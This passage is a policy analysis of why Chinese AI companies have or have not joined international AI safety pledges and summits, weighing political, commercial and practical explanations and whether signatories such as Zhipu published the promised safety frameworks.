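No Chinese company has joined the Seoul list since the warnings, but this is weak evidence of political influence, because the official page records no additions from any country after February 2025. Interest in the pledge seems to have faded everywhere, and Chinese travel advice can't explain why Western companies stopped joining.

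The date of the warnings is also uncertain. According to the Journal, one founder cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. If officials were advising some people that early, several events in the "before" group belong in the "after" group, but nobody outside the companies can tell which ones.

The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 is a stronger test of the prediction because it took place in New York. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council alongside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) added that Reuters had two sources for DeepSeek's expected participation.

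These reports appeared before the meeting, so they do not show that either company spoke. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), written afterwards, opens with the scientist Yoshua Bengio, then Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

If DeepSeek and Moonshot did speak, politics could still have been the reason. The foreign ministry treats the UN as the main channel for AI governance, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was reportedly investigating both companies that week, so they would have had reason to please the government by accepting the invitation. The travel advice would then have been a default that officials could waive for a venue they liked.

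### Do events in China draw more senior people?

This prediction fits the record best. In Beijing, the chief executives of Zhipu and RealAI, an AI security company, signed the IDAIS statement. In Venice six months later, the only signatory from a Chinese company was Zhipu's chief scientist. In Shanghai, the scientists presented their statement to senior executives of Chinese technology companies. The government has behaved similarly. Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person in July 2026 (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*), but sent a deputy to Paris.

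Company staff also take part in Chinese-led international projects. Employees of Tencent, MiniMax, ZTE and Sina Weibo contributed alongside foreign academics to a safety and governance report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference.

Distance explains much of this without any politics. A chief executive can attend a meeting across town in an afternoon, but a trip to Venice takes most of a week. Comparing executives' attendance at foreign safety meetings with their foreign business trips would separate the effects of distance and politics, but no public record allows that comparison. For example, if Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, flew to see customers in Europe but sent a deputy to safety events there, distance would not be the reason.

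### Why Liang Wenfeng missed Paris

Liang's absence is the most quoted example of political control, but the evidence that politics caused it is thin. Just before the summit, an Associated Press report in the Macau Daily Times listed him among the invited guests and said it was unclear whether he would come. Some weeks later, the Journal reported that he had declined, according to the Taipei Times summary, which gives no reason. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025) contradicts this in its headline, but its text mentions only an invitation, so the Journal's version is more credible.

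Officials may have advised Liang not to go. France is an American ally, and the Journal mentioned his refusal in its report on the travel advice. But he also tends to avoid public events. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes two rare interviews with one Chinese outlet, in 2023 and 2024, and little else. Trivium China (2025) thought DeepSeek had probably turned down an invitation from its own provincial government the same month. He did accept invitations from Premier Li Qiang and Xi, which few Chinese founders would refuse.

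He had practical reasons too. DeepSeek had a small staff, had become world famous only two weeks earlier, and was already in a dispute with Italy's data protection authority. He might not have wanted to face European officials and reporters.

Liang's refusal is weak evidence that officials advised him against the trip, because he was likely to decline anyway. Suppose there was a 95% chance he would decline if officials had advised against the trip, and an 80% chance if they had said nothing. Someone who initially thought advice and silence equally likely should then put the chance of advice at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. The 95% and 80% figures are guesses, but Liang is so private that any plausible figures would give a similar result.

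### Two similar pledges, one at home and one abroad

In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared the pledge with the Seoul text and found similar promises, some in identical words. In both, companies promise to have testers attack their models to look for severe dangers, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety.

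The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* lists Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud company Volcano Engine, 01.AI and Zhipu, and Singer adds DeepSeek. Of these six, only Zhipu and 01.AI also signed the Seoul commitments. The other four were evidently willing to make public safety promises, so a general dislike of such promises doesn't explain why they didn't sign the Seoul commitments.

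The obvious difference between the domestic pledge and the British and Korean document is the sponsor. A think tank under the industry ministry announced the domestic pledge, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the work. Singer considers this backing critical. A company that signs a document with such backing knows that at least one ministry approves, whereas it would have to guess before signing the British and Korean one.

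But the texts also differ. Companies that sign the Seoul commitments agree to define intolerable risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The Chinese pledge focuses more on data security, infrastructure and open-source releases. A company might prefer it simply because it is easier to keep. Signing at home could also give the company influence, since the alliance's earlier work on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes contributed to binding rules.

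This comparison is the best evidence in the record that politics matters, because it covers the same companies within a few months and involves no travel. But it can't separate the effect of the ministry's approval from the effects of the weaker promise and the chance to shape regulation. Chinese companies would probably see the approval and the influence over regulation as parts of the same relationship with the ministry.

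### Other explanations

Commercial benefit doesn't seem to fully explain which companies sign foreign safety pledges. Such pledges should appeal most to companies with foreign customers, and MiniMax fits this pattern, since it earns most of its revenue outside mainland China. But Alibaba, which sells cloud services around the world and attended the Bletchley summit, has never signed the Seoul commitments. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a fairly direct commercial benefit, because it helps a developer show that it complies with European law. Yet the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report grading developers on safety by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had taken no public position on the code.

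All three Chinese signatories were start-ups. If small safety teams had kept companies from signing, the signatories should have been the giants instead. A shortage of staff better explains what the signatories failed to do afterwards.

No visa refusal for a Chinese company's delegate to these summits has come to light. A refusal could explain a company's absence from Paris or New Delhi, but a company doesn't need a visa to sign a document or answer a questionnaire. Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2026 index, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

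**American sanctions.** Zhipu is the clearest counterexample. It answered the institute's surveys in 2025 and 2026, after the US government had put it on an export blacklist. The blacklist restricts what suppliers may send to Zhipu but does not stop foreigners from inviting its staff to meetings. The listing may even have made safety work more attractive to Zhipu. The Biggish reported that the company was turning to customers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East and presenting itself as following international safety standards.

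DeepSeek has come under American pressure too. The US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove its products just before the Wuzhen internet summit of November 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). That order can't be why DeepSeek stayed off the Seoul list, because the company had already been absent from it for two and a half years.

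**Exclusion by Western hosts.** The hosts of the main summits did not exclude Chinese companies. Britain admitted Alibaba and Tencent, the Paris organisers invited Liang, and Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies beforehand. Exclusion may help explain why Chinese developers did not report under the G7's voluntary scheme, since the Future of Life Institute marks all three in its index as "not based in G7 nation". But the explanation is incomplete, because Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in G7 countries and did not report either.

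A Chinese founder could have stayed away from the New Delhi summit for any of several reasons, even if no official had intervened. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, India and China are rivals, and TIME described the event as partly a trade fair for the host.

The best explanation for the differences between companies is how interested their leaders are. Zhipu's chief executive and chief scientist each signed an IDAIS statement about severe risks from AI, and the company kept taking part afterwards. A possible political explanation is that officials trust Zhipu, which has state investors, to represent China abroad. Both explanations fit what Zhipu has done, and they differ only over what officials told Zhipu and its competitors in private.

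### Missing invitations and a small sample

The number of Chinese companies that attended Bletchley doesn't show how freely they could take part unless we also know how many were invited. Alibaba and Tencent came. If Britain invited only those two, every Chinese company it asked accepted, but if it invited eight, three-quarters declined.

Singer's report about Seoul shows that several companies were approached and only one signed at the time. He does not name the companies or describe how they answered. Some may have asked an official, some may have found the text too strict, and some may never have passed the message to anyone senior.

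There have been only four summits, and their focus changed. Bletchley was mostly about severe risks, while Paris and New Delhi gave more room to business and investment. A company interested only in severe risks would have had less reason to attend the later ones. The travel warnings, DeepSeek's sudden fame and Zhipu's blacklisting also came within about two months in early 2025, so a change in who took part since then could have any of several causes.

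Organisers could improve the evidence with little effort by publishing how many Chinese companies they invited and how many accepted, without naming them. Inviting the same companies to similar workshops in Shanghai and Singapore would improve it further, because the subject and host would stay the same while the country changed.

### Did the signatories keep their promises?

None of the three Chinese signatories is known to have kept the central promise of the Seoul commitments, to publish a framework explaining how the company would judge and manage severe risks. The organisers expected these frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, includes Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies that had not published one. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026,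 confirms that Zhipu had not.

METR's list of signatories that failed to publish a framework also includes France's Mistral, America's Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published one, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower.

All three Chinese companies are therefore among the six that published nothing of the kind. If nationality made no difference, that would happen by chance about 2% of the time:

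(6 × 5 × 4) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.018

The figure suggests a pattern but does not show that nationality is the cause. Several of the six are fairly small developers, and writing a framework takes specialists, whom Google already employs. Size does not fully explain the pattern, though, since Magic AI is also a start-up and published a framework.

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) safe and under control. It preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached that level. That reason is weak under the Seoul promise, which asks companies to set their limits before a model becomes dangerous.

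Chinese law is unlikely to prevent a company from publishing a framework, which can describe thresholds and responsibilities without user data, model weights or secret test results. A company might still hesitate to announce when it would stop developing a model if it thinks the government should make that decision. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for this attitude and called deferring entirely to official guidance "complete passivity".

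American companies have followed the wording of the commitments more closely, but according to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. A published framework is easier to check than an unpublished one, though it does not bind a company that can rewrite it.

Signing the Seoul commitments has made little visible difference in China. The institute's reviewers gave Zhipu, which signed, an overall score of 0.88 out of 4.3, and Alibaba, which did not, 0.87. They also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about how its models tend to misbehave.
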